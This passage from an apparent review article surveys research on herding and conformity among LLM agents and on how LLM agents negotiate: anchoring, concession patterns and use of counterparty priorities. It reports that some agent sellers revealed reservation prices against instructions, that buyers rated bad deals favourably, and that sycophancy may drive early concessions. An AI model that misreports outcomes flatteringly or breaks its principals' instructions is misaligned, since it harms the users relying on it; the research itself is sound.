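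BenchForm has five protocols. In one, the model answers alone. In the other four, six scripted agents answer before it. Two of these have a single round, with the agents all right in one and all wrong in the other. In the trust protocol, the agents are right for several rounds and then wrong in the last one. The doubt protocol reverses this, with wrong answers until the last round. Nobody tells the model which of the earlier answers were correct.

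| Model | Wrong answers corrected when peers were right | Right answers lost when peers were wrong | Right answers lost, trust | Right answers lost, doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 98.7% | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.9% | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

The first two columns of figures help distinguish learning from copying. Qwen2 7B followed its peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. Qwen2 72B accepted corrections about twice as often as errors, and Llama 3.1 405B about three times as often. The larger models weighed their peers' answers against their own knowledge, though not very reliably.

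The trust protocol raised the share of right answers that Llama 3 70B lost from 14.7 to 44.4 per cent. Deferring to peers who have been right before is reasonable, even though it led to errors here. The loss grew with the number of earlier rounds, from 33.9 per cent after one to 44.4 per cent after five.

Weng and colleagues also count the losses in the doubt protocol as conformity, but there the peers give the right answer in the last round, so a model that answers wrongly has moved away from them. Avoiding the answer of a group that has always been wrong is also a form of learning. The largest models in the five main series lost, on average, 23.5 per cent of their right answers when peers were wrong in a single round, 31.3 per cent under the trust protocol and 47.2 per cent under the doubt protocol. The losses under doubt show that models can be too suspicious of their peers as well as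 too trusting.

The independence rate is the share of the questions a model answers correctly alone that it still answers correctly under both trust and doubt. The rate rose with model size, from 19.6 per cent for Qwen2 7B to 57.6 per cent for Qwen2 72B, but even the larger model got more than two in five of these questions wrong under trust, doubt or both.

Weng and colleagues tried two remedies for conformity. Prompts that described the model as an independent thinker raised the independence rate from 28.6 to 40.0 per cent for Llama 3 70B and from 57.6 to 68.6 per cent for Qwen2 72B. Asking Llama 3 70B to double-check its answer raised its rate to 68.5 per cent. But double-checking made Qwen2 72B more likely to adopt trusted peers' wrong answers, with losses rising from 30.5 to 45.0 per cent.

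Asking agents why they switched cannot replace such tests. When Weng and colleagues questioned models about answers they had changed, Llama 3 70B reported being influenced by the others in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B in 7 of 260.

### Confidence in oneself and in others

The cascade model predicts that agents will switch answers when their own evidence is weak and others' evidence is strong. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, tested this mainly on GPT-4o mini, using multiple-choice questions about facts and opinions. They measured the agent's confidence as the probability the model assigned to its answer. They then showed the agent one peer's answer and recorded the flip rate, the share of cases in which the agent changed its answer.

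The study's other main variable is "perceived confidence" in the peer. In the basic test, this is the probability the agent had given to the peer's answer beforehand, so it measures how plausible the answer was to the agent, not how sure the peer was. The agent changed its answer in 48 per cent of cases when the peer gave the agent's second choice, and in 29 per cent when the peer gave the option the agent had rated least likely. It switched most often when it had low confidence in its own answer and rated the peer's as plausible, which is a reasonable way to learn from others.

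Following the peer still reduced accuracy on factual questions from 49 to 45 per cent. The researchers always had the peer give the agent's second choice, which is right less often than its first. An agent that treats such a peer as an independent source will be misled.

Descriptions of the peer mattered less on average. A peer described as having a graduate degree changed the agent's answer 51 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a peer with a high-school diploma. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, an expert in the right field changed the agent's answer 72 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for an expert in another field.

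In a second test, five agents answered questions on which the model was unsure, then revised their answers after seeing the other four. The "strong" condition gave the peers graduate degrees, included their reasons and listed disagreeing peers first. The "weak" condition gave them high-school diplomas, left out the reasons and listed agreeing peers first. The table shows the results for factual questions, and its last column gives the share of unanimous groups that were right.

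| Condition | Flip rate | Unanimous groups | Unanimous and right | Right, if unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peers | – | 13% | 4% | about 31% |
| No peers, step-by-step reasoning | – | 28% | 23% | about 82% |
| Peers, random presentation | 55% | 56% | 18% | about 32% |
| Peers, weak condition | 36% | 69% | 16% | about 23% |
| Peers, strong condition | 63% | 54% | 29% | about 54% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that well-designed herding can improve a group's accuracy, because the strong condition scored highest at 29 per cent. But they counted a group as right only if all five agents agreed, so the score depends on agreement as well as knowledge. With random presentation, seeing peers' responses made unanimity four times as common, but unanimous answers were no more likely to be right. They were more likely to be right in the strong condition, perhaps because its agents could read one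 another's reasons. Agents that reasoned alone agreed much less often, but were right about four times in five when they did.

Telling the agents to "be agreeable" or "be stubborn" left the flip rate on these questions at 55 per cent. Changing what the agents see would be a better way to control herding. The highest flip rate in the five-agent test was 63 per cent, in the strong condition, but the rate reached 83 per cent with a single peer on one set of opinion questions.

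### When agents create the majority they follow

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, published in October 2026, Hashemi and colleagues used a design in which one agent's error could spread to the next. This could not happen in the Asch-style experiments or BenchForm, because all the peers followed a script. They based the design on Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs to download in several separate online markets, some of which showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

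The new study used 48 computer-generated songs and 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent had a persona with favourite genres. It picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of those songs to recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents saw no information about earlier choices. In sixteen other groups of 720, agents saw a running count of recommendations, which started at zero in each group. Eight of these groups saw the songs in random order and eight saw the most recommended songs first.

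To measure how far a group moved from independent taste, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = the sum over all songs of p × ln(p/q),

where p is a song's share of recommendations in the group that saw the counts, and q is its share in the group that did not. D is zero if the shares are identical. If two songs would each get half of the recommendations independently but end up with 90 and 10 per cent, D is 0.37.

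Every model diverged significantly from its independent baseline. The average divergence was about nine times that of people when the songs were in random order, and about four times when they were ranked by popularity. Models without a reasoning mode diverged two to three times as far as those with one. Parallel groups using the same model also ended up with different favourites, which is characteristic of a cascade.

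The table shows how well a song's popularity among the first 30 agents or people predicted its popularity among later ones, and how well overall popularity matched independent taste. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

| Group and order of songs | Popularity among the first 30 agents or people and among later ones | Independent taste and popularity |
|---|---|---|
| People, random | 0.32 | 0.74 |
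| People, by popularity | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5, random | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5, by popularity | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B, random | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 4B, by popularity | 1.00 | 0.12 |

When songs were listed in order of popularity, the choices of the first 30 Gemma agents in effect determined those of the other 690. GPT-5's choices stayed much closer to the ones it made independently. In general, models that scored higher on a broad capability index herded less.

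Human groups also corrected themselves. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab markets that displayed download counts, later downloads matched independent taste better than earlier ones. In the agent groups that saw songs by popularity, the match changed by about zero on average. Designers therefore can't rely on time to fix an early error, although some models were already close to their independent taste and had little to correct, and a longer run might have shown a recovery.

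Ordering songs by popularity makes it hard to tell whether agents follow the counts or favour the top of the list. Without visible counts, most of the models favoured the top much less than people did, so Hashemi and colleagues think they have probably understated how much more the models respond to popularity than people do. This assumes that displaying counts doesn't itself draw the models to the top. Listing the least popular songs first would test that assumption. Groups that saw the songs in random order, where position didn't depend on popularity, also herded.

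Differences in the task may explain some of the gap between models and people. People chose music to download for themselves, whereas the agents chose what to recommend to others, so the agents had a better reason to consider what others liked. The experiment shows that early choices can override the agents' own tastes. Because there is no correct song to choose, it doesn't show how often a cascade would lead the agents to a false conclusion.

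### Showing the votes and the voters

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, studied voting on questions with right answers. Four agents, running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, worked on 198 graduate-level science questions. Each could propose an answer or vote for an existing one, and a new proposal restarted the vote. By default, the answers were anonymous and the votes hidden.

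When agents could see the votes so far, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8 per cent of the time, compared with 54.1 per cent when they could not. The 13.7-point increase is evidence of herding, but the 54.1 per cent is not, because a good answer is likely to attract both the first vote and later ones. Some of the increase may be due to persuasion, since agents who saw the votes also saw the reasons for them. Some agents cited the existing majority when they explained their choice.

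When the agents could see which model had written each answer, three of the four voted for their own answers more often, and GPT-5's rate of doing so rose from 81.0 to 88.4 per cent. Ties rose from 14.1 to 23.2 per cent of questions, and the share of questions on which GPT-5's answer won rose from 29.8 to 40.9 per cent.

Hiding both votes and names avoids these effects, but it doesn't guarantee a good decision. With the default settings, the group answered 87.4 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 85.9 per cent for the best model alone. That difference could easily be due to chance. At least one agent had the right answer on 95.5 per cent of the questions, so the group failed to choose an available right answer on at least 8 per cent of them.

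### Better individuals and worse majorities

Conformity can make an individual agent more accurate. Let a be the agent's accuracy alone and c the chance that its peers' shared answer is right. Let r be the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when the peers are right, and w the share of its right answers that it loses when they are wrong. If it never abandons a right answer that its peers share, and its errors are unrelated to theirs, seeing their answer changes its accuracy by

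(1 − a) × c × r − a × (1 − c) × w.

In BenchForm's single-round protocols, Qwen2 72B switched from a wrong answer to its peers' right one 56.1 per cent of the time, and from a right answer to its peers' wrong one 28.9 per cent of the time. At those rates, if the agent and its peers are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, seeing the peers' answers raises the agent's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. With its own accuracy still at 70 per cent, the agent gains as long as the peers are right more than about 55 per cent of the time. Qwen2 7B, which copies its peers' answers almost every time, would gain only 0.7 points if it and its peers were each right 70 per cent of the time. The gain is smaller if the peers run on the same model as the agent, because they will tend to be wrong on the same questions.

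The argument against conformity is that it can make group decisions less reliable. A majority is more reliable than its members only to the extent that they make different errors, and an agent that copies others adds no evidence. The cascade model shows that copying can help individual agents and still harm the group. When each agent's signal is right 70 per cent of the time, copying cuts the error rate of later agents from 30 per cent to about 15.5 per cent. But a majority vote among eleven independent agents would be wrong only 7.8 per cent of the time, about half the error rate with copying.

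A protocol can keep both benefits by controlling when agents see each other's answers. Soffer and colleagues recommend that every agent commit to an answer before it sees any other, and that the organiser combine those answers before opening the discussion. In the example with eleven agents, an agent that then adopts the majority's answer is right 92.2 per cent of the time, more often than it could be alone or in a cascade. If a discussion and a second vote follow, the organiser should keep the first count, because a larger majority in the second vote may result only from copying.

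Making the agents themselves more stubborn is less promising. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) compared 23 models and found that measures that helped models resist wrong peers generally also made them less willing to accept correct ones. Reasoning helped models both resist wrong peers and accept correct ones on questions they could work out, but the trade-off remained on two sets of difficult factual questions.

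Secret first votes don't protect a group from errors its members already share. If a model misreads the evidence 30 per cent of the time and eleven copies all make the same errors, their majority will also be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Using different models can reduce that risk, provided they don't make the same mistakes.

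## Opening offers and concessions in negotiation

Unlike a vote, a negotiation produces a result only if both sides accept the same terms, so each agent has to decide what to offer first, how quickly to concede and when to stop.

### One house and two limits

Suppose a seller asks $240,000 for a house but would accept as little as $225,000, and a buyer would pay at most $235,000. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept. Both sides gain from a deal at any price between the limits, which is called the bargaining range. At the midpoint of $230,000, each side does $5,000 better than its limit. At $227,000, the buyer gains $8,000 and the seller $2,000. Each side knows only its own limit, so it has to guess how wide the range is.

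A concession is a move from one's previous offer towards the other side's position, and a concession curve traces one side's offers from turn to turn. An anchor is an early figure that pulls later offers and the final price towards itself. It can do this without anyone making an error of judgement. If the two sides always meet halfway between their first offers, a buyer who answers $240,000 with $220,000 pays $230,000, and one who answers with $212,000 pays $226,000. A high opening price can also be evidence that the seller's lowest acceptable price is high. An anchor biases an agent only if it moves the agent further than such reasons justify.

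### Measuring the pace of concessions

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used this sale to compare language models with people. Both sides knew the asking price, the details of the house and recent sale prices nearby. The human data came from an earlier experiment. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini) each played both sides of 100 negotiations.

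An older formula sets the share of its range that a negotiator has conceded to tᵏ, where t is the share of the time that has passed. With k = 2, the negotiator has moved a quarter of the way at half-time and hurries at the end. With k = ½, it has already moved about 71 per cent of the way. No value of k describes someone who holds firm, gives way quickly and then holds firm again, so Shah and colleagues fitted a different curve to each side's offers:

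offer at turn x = d + b × tanh(ax − c).

The function tanh climbs in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The curve's centre is d, b is half the total movement, a sets its pace, and c sets when the change is fastest. For example, a seller might follow the curve 235 + 5 × tanh(3 − x), in thousands of dollars, for six turns. The seller's price starts just under $240,000, is still $238,800 after two turns, drops to $231,200 by the fourth, and ends at about $230,000.

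The study derives two measures from the curve. Burstiness is the pace multiplied by the span b, which gives the peak speed of concession, or $5,000 a turn in the example. (Shah and colleagues first rescale both numbers to lie between 0 and 1, so the published values only compare negotiations within the study.) The rigidity index is

1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T),

where T is the number of turns. The steep stretch between the curve's two sharpest bends lasts 1.32/|a| turns. In the example that is 1.32 turns out of six, so the index is 0.78. A high value means a short burst of concessions between periods of holding firm, and a value near 0 means steady concessions throughout.

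The index is not very informative about an agent that hardly changes its offer, because it ignores the size of the changes. If an agent repeats one offer, any pace of concession fits its curve equally well. Elsewhere, Shah and colleagues describe rigidity as the share of turns without a concession, which is a different quantity from the index.

### Deals at the seller's floor

The table gives medians for negotiations in ordinary language, with prices in thousands of dollars.

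| | Centre of buyer's offers | Centre of seller's offers | Deal | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 230.5 | 229.5 | 230.0 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 225.0 | 227.5 | 228.5 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | 225.0 | 226.5 | 226.3 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 225.0 | 228.0 | 225.0 | 0.008 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 225.0 | 227.0 | 225.0 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

Shah and colleagues call the centre of each side's offers the "anchor" and also describe it as the opening offer. The figures are better read as the general level of each side's offers, because if they were opening offers, the typical human buyer would have started by offering more than the typical human seller was asking. People's offers centred close to the midpoint, while every model's buyers' offers centred on the seller's floor.

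People also settled at the midpoint. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini settled at the floor, which gave the buyer the whole $10,000. GPT-4.1 nano came closest to an even split, with $6,500 for the buyer and $3,500 for the seller. When the agents could exchange only numbers, no median deal changed by more than $500.

When GPT-4.1 mini played both buyer and seller, the buyer paid $225,000, the best price it could possibly get, so the seller was the weak negotiator in these deals. This shows an imbalance between roles rather than a general lack of skill. Shah and colleagues instead interpret the model's low rigidity as a sign that its buyer complied too readily.

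When negotiating in ordinary language, sellers run by GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini often revealed their reservation price early, which the study says was against their instructions. A buyer who knows the lowest price a seller will accept has little reason to offer more. However, GPT-4.1 nano's sellers still got the highest price of the four models, so disclosure can't fully explain the low prices.

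The prompt may partly explain the pattern. The study includes buyer prompts from a later experiment, and they set a target price of $225,000, the lowest price the seller would accept. A buyer with that prompt is following its instructions when it keeps offering $225,000.

The later experiment varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time pressure each side faced. o4-mini's median price was $235,000 for a buyer with good alternatives and no hurry, and $233,800 for one with no alternatives and an impatient family, although the buyer with alternatives should pay less. GPT-4o mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1 nano at $235,000 in five of them. Background information affected GPT-4.1 mini's prices more than bargaining power did. Its prices ranged from $230,000 to $233,800, but it settled at $225,000 every time when the researchers removed the description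 of the house and the neighbouring sales.

Shah and colleagues tested only four small models from one company, which is too narrow a sample to support their conclusion that better models do not negotiate better.

### How far a high opening price moves the deal

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, deliberately varied the seller's opening price. Their agents bargained over 161 items from Craigslist, a classified-ads website. Each side had a target price and a randomly assigned personality. In one condition, they prompted the seller to open above its target, without specifying a price. In another, they also warned the buyer that the seller was using this tactic. Each condition had 322 simulations, two per item.

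The table rescales the study's scores so that 0 is the buyer's target price and 100 is the seller's. Each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| Average price on the scale | Ordinary opening | High opening | High opening, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 99 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 56 | 94 | 85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 41 | 85 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69 | 97 | 83 |

The instruction to open high raised the price by 26 to 44 points, and most sellers got nearly their full target. In one example, a seller wanted $2,550 for an apartment and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. They settled at $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and at $2,450 when it opened at $2,750. The final price rose by $300 although the opening price rose by only $200, so the seller may also have bargained harder once its prompt mentioned the tactic.

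When the buyer was warned that the opening price was a tactic, the price increase shrank by about a sixth for GPT-4o and about half for Qwen2.5. A warned buyer knows that the opening price is a poor guide to the seller's limit, so the remaining increase suggests bias rather than sensible inference.

The study also tested two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, as buyers. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The sellers ran on GPT-4o for the first two buyers in the table and on Qwen2.5 for the others.

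| Increase in price, in points | Buyer not warned | Buyer warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 22 |
| o1 | 28 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 29 | 14 |
| QwQ | 18 | 0 |

Without a warning, the reasoning model o1 was as susceptible to a high opening offer as GPT-4o. QwQ, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5, resisted better with or without a warning, and when warned, it paid no more after a high opening than after an ordinary one. Reasoning alone therefore protected only QwQ, while reasoning combined with a warning helped both models. Both also paid less than the non-reasoning models when the seller did not open high.

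Personality made no detectable difference to how susceptible agents were to the anchor. The prompts described each agent with adjectives for five traits, including agreeableness and extraversion. For buyers, the correlations between these traits and susceptibility ranged from −0.09 to 0.10. With 322 simulations, a correlation has to reach about 0.11 to be statistically significant, so a small effect is possible but a large one is unlikely.

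GPT-4o buyers paid more when the seller opened with a high price, but they were also more satisfied with the negotiation. On a questionnaire they filled in after each deal, their rating of the process rose from 5.30 to 5.42 out of 7. Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyers treated the seller's concessions as a success. A user who asks an agent how a negotiation went may therefore get a favourable account of a bad deal.

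More recent work also finds links between opening offers and final terms. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) had frontier models negotiate 100 sales against themselves, and the first proposal strongly predicted the final price whether the models' randomness setting was 0 or 1. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply contracts, with the buyer opening 1,080 negotiations and the seller opening another 1,080. Opening terms influenced the final contract without determining it, and the link was weaker when the seller opened.

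### Opening first and taking offers back

If figures named early in a negotiation pull the final price towards them, a buyer might gain by naming one before the seller does. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AgoraBench, a benchmark of nine market conditions such as monopoly and payment by instalments. The table shows the average price that three buyers paid for a camera in the simplest market.

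| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.6 | $432.1 | $422.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.2 | $455.4 | $434.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.4 | $476.0 | $485.6 |

When the seller's opening price was $30 lower, the final price was $5 to $15 lower. Two buyers did best when they made the first offer, which Oh and colleagues see as a possible first-mover advantage, but Gemini 1.5 Flash did worst when it did so. Each average comes from about ten negotiations, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The same figures appeared in an earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), and the models tested are old by the standards of late 2026.

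Opening first helps only if the offer leaves room to concede. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model without negotiation training opened below its own target only 3 per cent of the time. In one case, it opened at its target of $209 for an item listed at $275 and eventually paid the full $275. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) changed how two models reasoned before they answered, and their opening offers as buyers fell by 3.74 per cent of the list price. They then conceded 1.78 points more during the talks, so the agreed price fell by 1.95 points, about half as much as the opening offer.

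Oh and colleagues also found that some buyers reversed their own offers, especially buyers running on smaller models. In their example, a GPT-4o mini buyer with a $500 budget offered $480 for a camera. The seller came down from $550 to $515, and the buyer lowered its offer to $475. The seller came down to $500, and the buyer dropped to $450. When the seller refused, the buyer went back to $480 and the seller accepted.

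The buyer ended where it had started, so its two lower offers gained it nothing. The seller also made a mistake in its private reasoning, rejecting $450 as below its cost although it had begun the negotiation with a floor of $400. If the seller had kept to its original floor, the buyer might have got a better price by holding at $450. Oh and colleagues do not report how often buyers reverse their offers, so the example shows only that it happens.

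### Trading across issues

When two sides negotiate only over price, each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. With several issues, both can gain by conceding on the issues they care about less. Suppose two companies negotiate over the delivery date and the length of a warranty. Company A gives the delivery date 70 points and the warranty 30, and company B does the reverse.

| Agreement | A's points | B's points | Total |
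|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues evenly | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Give each side its priority | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Give each side the other's priority | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The even split wastes 40 points, although it looks fair. An agreement is Pareto-efficient if no other agreement would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The even split is not Pareto-efficient, because both sides prefer the trade.

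Sharing information about priorities can produce a better deal for both sides, but private knowledge of the other side's priorities can also help one side get more for itself. Suppose that B would accept any agreement worth at least 40 points and A knows this. A can demand its whole priority plus three-sevenths of B's, which leaves B with exactly 40 points and gives A about 83.

Agents can miss trades that would benefit both sides if they settle on the first workable division. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents repeatedly divided resources. When an agent explicitly proposed what the other should take, it typically did so in the first message, before either had shared any information. Accepting these proposals led to poor divisions more often than not. (Some shopping assistants similarly accept the first offer they get in a market.) The pairs repeated an earlier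 division in 55.1 per cent of rounds when it had stayed within the available resources, but in only 0.6 per cent when it had exceeded them. They corrected obvious failures but often kept workable divisions that could have been better for both.

### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can use information about the other side's priorities. A buyer and a seller, both running on the reasoning model Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, warranty and delivery date. The researchers drew each side's priorities at random. In some conditions, an agent saw a ranked summary of the other side's priorities.

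The scores below run from 0, the point at which an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller information about the buyer raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The seller's loss is small enough that it could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the gain one would expect. These averages may cover only completed deals, as those in the study's second experiment do. If so, and if failed negotiations were counted as 0, the buyer's average would stay at about 0.56 and the seller's would fall from 0.39 to 0.31.

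The agents had understood the information. Cosentino and colleagues compared each agent's beliefs about the other side's priorities, as written in its reasoning, with that side's true top five. Informed buyers passed 70 per cent accuracy by the middle of the negotiation. Before the first offer, one buyer correctly noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual servicing.

Sellers then moved their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted, but gained little or nothing on their own priorities in those turns. When the two sides wanted different options for a feature such as the interior, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or the interior got almost the same price as sellers who did not (a difference of less than $1,000).

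In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was strongly related to the first price either side proposed, but only weakly related to the weight each side placed on price. This evidence is less direct than that from the Craigslist experiment, because the researchers did not vary the opening price. It also concerns only part of the deal, since price made up 17 per cent of the buyer's total priorities.

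Information still helped the pair somewhat. When both sides had it, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148 and their agreements came closer to being Pareto-efficient. But the agents didn't use it for their own advantage.

In a second experiment, the agents had to plan a trade before each offer by choosing something to concede and something to demand in return, then combining the two into a package. Among informed agents, the average distance from an efficient deal barely changed, from 0.053 to 0.058. Failed talks rose from 13 to 20 per cent. That increase may be chance, because the study's two runs without information or plans differed by more, with 13 and 5 per cent of talks failing.

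One exchange suggests why planning didn't help. The buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in price for its old car. The seller ignored that offer and proposed free accessories if the trade-in price went back to $5,000. Each package made sense by itself, but the seller's removed the higher trade-in price that the buyer wanted in exchange for the down payment. A useful plan has to depend on how the other side responds over several turns.

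Cosentino and colleagues repeated both experiments with DeepSeek-R1. Telling the seller the buyer's priorities helped the buyer again, by 0.070, and this time the rate of failed talks hardly changed. Planned trades again brought no clear gain in efficiency.

### Reasoning, agreeableness or the prompt

These failures could come from poor reasoning, from training that makes models agreeable, or from the instructions. To separate the causes, researchers would have to change one while keeping the other two fixed, and existing experiments do this only in part.

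Longer reasoning helps with some of the problems. The best evidence is QwQ's resistance to high opening prices, because QwQ was compared with Qwen2.5, a model from the same family. In AgoraBench, switching on GPT-5.1's reasoning mode raised its average score as a buyer of single products from 1.85 to 2.00 out of 3, but DeepSeek-V3.2's score did not improve. The score combines the buyer's savings with how well the product matches what it wanted. Both models in Cosentino and colleagues' study reasoned at length and identified the other side's priorities but still gave concessions away, so identifying priorities is evidently easier than planning a series of offers around them.

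*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes agreeableness as a separate cause. A model that has become sycophantic through training on human ratings may concede early even when it can work out a better move. This explanation fits the seller in the car sale better than the Qwen3 buyer, which usually moved its offers away from what it believed the seller wanted. A general tendency to please should affect both roles, as it may have with DeepSeek-R1, whose buyers and sellers were both accommodating. Takenami and colleagues found that agreeable personas were no more susceptible to anchors than disagreeable ones, but describing a model as agreeable in a prompt is a poor test of the effects of training.

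Training can change how a model concedes. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, taught the small model to open low and concede gradually. Training it instead to imitate example negotiations made it concede too much in 29.4 per cent of cases. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer trained with rewards had a budget of $56 for an item that cost the seller $23.24. It raised its offer from $25 to $30 and closed the deal there, gaining about 79 per cent of the bargaining range between the seller's cost and its own budget.

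However, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found almost the opposite pattern: imitation made the model selective about deals, and reinforcement learning made it too eager to close them. The effect therefore seems to depend on the examples and rewards as well as the method. None of these results isolates agreeableness, because training in negotiation also teaches skill. A cleaner test would give one model the same prompt before and after its training on human ratings.

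The evidence for the prompt's effect is the most direct, because researchers can change the prompt without changing the model. Oh and colleagues prompted buyers to estimate the seller's cost and calculate their own gain. The table shows the buyer's average profit per negotiation against a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller, where profit is the budget minus the price and a failed negotiation counts as zero. The last column shows results for buyers whose offers followed a fixed schedule, rising in even steps from 50 to 100 per cent of their budget.

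| Buyer | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to estimate the seller's cost | Fixed schedule of offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $22.5 | $30.7 | $25.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6.1 | $19.6 | $40.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $14.4 | $24.1 | $6.3 |

All three buyers earned more with the new prompt and still closed at least 99 per cent of their deals. In a separate test on GPT-4o, asking the buyer to consider the seller's likely limit and flexibility worked about as well as giving it the full formula. Much of the weakness under the ordinary prompt therefore came from the models not considering these factors, which they could do usefully when prompted.

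The prompt explains less of what happened in the car sale. It told agents that "Making a deal is important!" and later urged them to converge, but buyers and sellers received the same pressure. The prompt also told informed agents never to give away for free what the other side wanted, yet the sellers often did. It is easier to prompt a model to estimate one number, such as the seller's cost, than to coordinate ten terms over many turns.

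Another possible remedy is to take some decisions away from the model, as the fixed schedule does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned more than six times as much with the schedule as with the ordinary prompt, even though a third of its negotiations failed. With the same schedule, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached a deal in only 12 per cent of its negotiations, so a program that sets the offers has to adapt to the other side's patience. The program could also store the reservation price and check each deal against it without showing it to the model, which would stop the agent from disclosing its limit in conversation.

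## Negotiating style and unequal bargaining skill

Two agents can make the same offer in different tones. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes a negotiator's style by its warmth and its dominance. Warmth is how much the negotiator attends to the other side's needs and the relationship, and dominance is how firmly it pursues its own interests. The two are independent, so a negotiator can be high in both. "I can see why you're fond of this chair, but I won't go above $60" is warm and dominant, while "Take $60 or stop wasting my time" is cold and dominant.

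### Three measures of success

Whether a negotiating style works depends on how success is measured. The deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement, the value claimed is how much one side gains compared with walking away, and the value created is the sum of both sides' gains.

Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a chair and every buyer would pay $60, which leaves $20 to divide. A harsh seller gets $16 of it in each deal but drives away half the buyers. A warm seller splits the $20 evenly and loses one buyer in ten.

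| Seller | Deal rate | Seller's gain per deal | Seller's average gain | Average gain of both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 50% | $16 | $8 | $10 |
| Warm | 90% | $10 | $9 | $18 |

The harsh seller does better in every deal it closes but earns less on average because it closes fewer deals. It would have to close more than 56 per cent of its negotiations to earn more than the warm seller. A study that reported only the prices of completed deals would make the harsh style look better. When a negotiation covers several issues, the value created also depends on whether the two sides trade concessions.

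### A tournament of prompts

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an online competition that Vaccaro, Curhan and three colleagues held in February 2025. Participants from more than 40 countries each wrote a prompt that told an agent how to negotiate and had to work for either side. They tested it in a practice sale of a used lamp, then entered it in a preliminary round about a used table. After seeing their results, they could revise the prompt for the final, where agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job.

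In all, 278 people took part, 254 of them in the preliminary round and 197 in the final. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini with little randomness, so differences in performance came mainly from the prompts.

The agents held 180,098 negotiations. That is exactly the number needed for every agent to meet every other agent twice in each scenario, once in each role:

254 × 253 + 3 × 197 × 196 = 180,098.

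The large number of negotiations makes each agent's average precise, but the comparison of styles is still based on a few hundred prompts and a single model.

In the price negotiations, the value claimed was the difference between the agreed price and the agent's best alternative, such as an offer from a used-furniture shop. A failed negotiation scored zero. In the negotiations over several issues, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points and got 500 if there was no deal, so walking away was better than accepting a deal worth less than 500. The organisers also counted messages and used a questionnaire to measure the impression an agent left on its counterpart. According to Vaccaro and Curhan's later account, the organisers measured style using human ratings of the agents' behaviour and an analysis of their messages.

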